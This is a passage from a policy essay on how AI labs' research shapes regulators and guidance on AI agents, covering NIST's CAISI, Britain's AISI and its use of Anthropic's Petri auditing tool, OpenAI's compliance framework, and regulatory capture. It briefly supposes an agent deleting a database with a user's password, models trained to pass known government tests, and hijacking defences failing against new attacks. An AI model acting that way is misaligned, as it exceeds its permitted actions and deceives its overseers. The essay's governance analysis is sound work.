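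CAISI also received replies from outside the labs, which it can compare with the labs' advice. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the defence company Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one for ordinary software. Princeton researchers argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable, far above today's level.

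Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If an agent deletes a database using a password its user gave it, for example, officials who look for intruders may not count the deletion as an incident, because nobody has broken in. If NIST changes its definition to cover such cases, that will be strong evidence of the labs' influence, provided the idea didn't come from somewhere else. The change would probably also be a good one, even though two companies with a stake in agents asked for it.

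So far, the inquiry shows that CAISI's staff summarised what companies told them, not that they agreed with it. The submissions also did not prompt the government's wider programme of work. NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, almost three weeks before the labs replied, though the labs may have talked to officials earlier.

The submissions are public, so a customer who sees OpenAI's guide for businesses cite CAISI's summary can check whether the cited point came from OpenAI itself.

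### British and European bodies

Casper and Mindermann report that Britain's AISI has used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, in its own testing of models. Petri has one AI agent build realistic situations and run the tested model through them. Other models then score the records and pass the most worrying ones to people. AISI's use of Petri is the clearest sign of a lab's influence in Britain. It is better evidence than a footnote because the lab's research changed what a government body does.

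Using Petri also makes AISI partly dependent on Anthropic. If Anthropic's researchers overlooked a kind of misbehaviour when they designed the tool, AISI could overlook it too, including when it tests Anthropic's models. Petri is open source, so AISI can reduce this risk by inspecting and changing the tool, provided its staff have time.

In May 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on adopting agents carefully. Inside Global Tech reports that data-protection authorities in Britain, France and Spain have also published on the subject. All of this came after OpenAI's white paper, but the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI or any other lab shaped the guidance.

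### When the law writes the lab's paper

In the EU and California, the best-documented influence is that of the law on the labs. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document serves as the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

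The evidence here passes the stronger tests. OpenAI states the purpose itself, and some of the wording its document shares with the Californian law is too unusual to be a coincidence. The document describes losing control of a model as including conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, which is the same list as in the law. OpenAI also adopts the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage. The law's other threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, but OpenAI mentions only deaths, although it introduces the figures as examples.

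Without the EU, OpenAI's document would probably not have a section on harmful manipulation. The document covers the same four kinds of risk as the EU's code: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own Preparedness Framework, and manipulation returned a year later in this document. The document does not yet include a method for measuring manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets levels of severity only for the other three.

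A sceptic can fairly call this a compliance document. OpenAI says it designed the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and its legal department oversees updates. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for cases where its practices go further than the law. But legal duties can also make a promise harder to weaken quietly. OpenAI commits to reviewing this document at least once a year and to publishing material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

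None of this does much to govern agents. The document never mentions AI agents by name, and it includes no approval gates, agent identifiers or ledgers of actions. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases", when the risk is that they evade human oversight. The 2023 white paper has more practical advice on agents, but these laws don't require OpenAI to follow it.

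The laws also built on earlier work. OpenAI credits METR, an organization outside the labs, with first proposing the kind of safety policy it draws on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted such policies voluntarily before California made them compulsory. The law then changed what OpenAI writes.

### Why regulators need the labs' research

The best argument for using the labs' research is that nobody else has the data. Outsiders could not have done Anthropic's study of its customers' agents or Google's analysis of its own training runs. A regulator who ignored company research would know far less about how people use agents and how often they approve agents' requests without reviewing them.

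Academic work can't yet fill the gap. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, searched for publications from 2020 to 2025 and found 54 specifically on governing agentic AI. They excluded 33 because they had not been formally peer-reviewed. The remaining 21 include none of the labs' governance papers, and Raji and Bashir classify only one as an empirical study. Most of the others are theoretical or legal.

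A search with different terms might have found more, and useful data on agents in everyday use came out in 2026, after the period they covered. Still, an agency that accepted only peer-reviewed research, and so read only those 21 papers, would avoid the labs' bias but have almost no measurements to work with.

### Agenda-setting and capture

The main worry about relying on the labs is regulatory capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this could happen in the United States. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals too heavily over others.

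The researchers counted how many of the 17 interviewees mentioned each way companies gain influence. Agenda-setting, which means affecting which issues officials consider at all, came first with 15, followed by direct advocacy with 13, influence over academic research with 10 and control of information with nine. Seven mentioned the deference that high-status companies receive, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

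These figures record what experts believe, so they don't show that companies set the agenda in 15 out of 17 policies. A channel that many experts mention may still have little effect. The sample is small, the interviews concern only the United States, and they took place before most official guidance on agents existed. The study is most useful as a list of possible channels of influence to investigate.

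Citations would show little of any agenda-setting, because it affects what a text leaves out. The labs' papers cover hijacked agents and tired approvers at length, and who pays when a model is at fault much less. Official guidance has a similar balance. Casper and Mindermann leave liability and insurance to future work. They also leave out agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals, a problem that only the model's developer can fix at the source.

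There are innocent explanations. CAISI is a standards body and has no power over liability. Engineers also know more about restricting an agent's permissions than about correcting its goals, so any honest guide would cover permissions in more detail. But an official who starts from the labs' papers will tend to focus on the problems the labs chose to study, even if every paper is accurate.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines what the labs choose to research. The study identified 1,178 papers on safety or reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as aligning and testing models, while attention to problems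 in use, such as bias, declined.

The researchers found large gaps in healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive or addictive features, hallucinations and copyright. In several of these areas, a company could lose money by publishing its findings. For instance, a study showing that an agent gives bad financial advice could help a customer sue.

But counting papers can't show why a company didn't write one, or whether it did the work and kept it private. Counting also ignores quality, so ten weak university studies would outweigh one excellent company study. The data end before Anthropic published its large study of agents in use, the kind of research that Strauss and colleagues found lacking. But that study covers agents used in software engineering more than agents that handle patients or pensions.

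An official document can contain the same sentence whether industry captured the regulator or the regulator took honest expert advice. A better way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an expert with no stake in the company would have written the provision differently. An independent security engineer would probably agree with the labs that a person shouldn't be asked to approve every action an agent takes, but might put more duties on the model's developer than the labs' papers do.

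### What regulators can ask for

Regulators can ask to see the data behind a finding before they rely on it. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions, for instance, depends on Claude's own classification. An agency could have independent reviewers read a random sample of the actions that Claude classed as reversible. If they read 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, because at a 1% error rate a sample that size would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time.

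That wouldn't be precise enough. If Claude had misclassified just under 1% of those actions, the true share of irreversible ones would be more than twice what Anthropic reported. Reviewers who read 3,000 without finding a mistake could lower the limit to 0.1%. The records belong to Anthropic's customers, so the reviewers would need a secure way to read them with names and other private details removed. This would take much less effort than repeating the study.

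Independent tests cost more. By the same arithmetic, the agency would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent is 99.9% reliable. It would need about 300,000 to show 99.999%, the top of the range that the Princeton researchers gave CAISI. If each run cost $2, the first test would cost $6,000 and the second $600,000, for one agent and one task. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

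Wei and colleagues recommend funding that doesn't depend on industry, along with more technical expertise in government. An agency without the money or expertise to run its own tests has to accept the lab's. Anthropic and Google have both asked the government for shared benchmarks, so they could hardly object in principle to government tests. The agency should write some of the tests itself and keep them secret, or developers may train their models to pass. It also has to keep updating them, because CAISI's work on hijacking has shown, according to Casper and Mindermann, that a defence that withstands familiar attacks can fail against new ones.

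Disclosing who supplied the text is the easiest of these measures. CAISI already publishes submissions, and IMDA has promised to acknowledge people who contribute feedback or case studies, but neither step shows who supplied which words. An agency could publish a short table with each set of guidance, naming any company that proposed a provision and noting whether that company sells a product that would satisfy the provision. The table should also list the suggestions the agency rejected, so readers can see whether officials ever refused a company anything.
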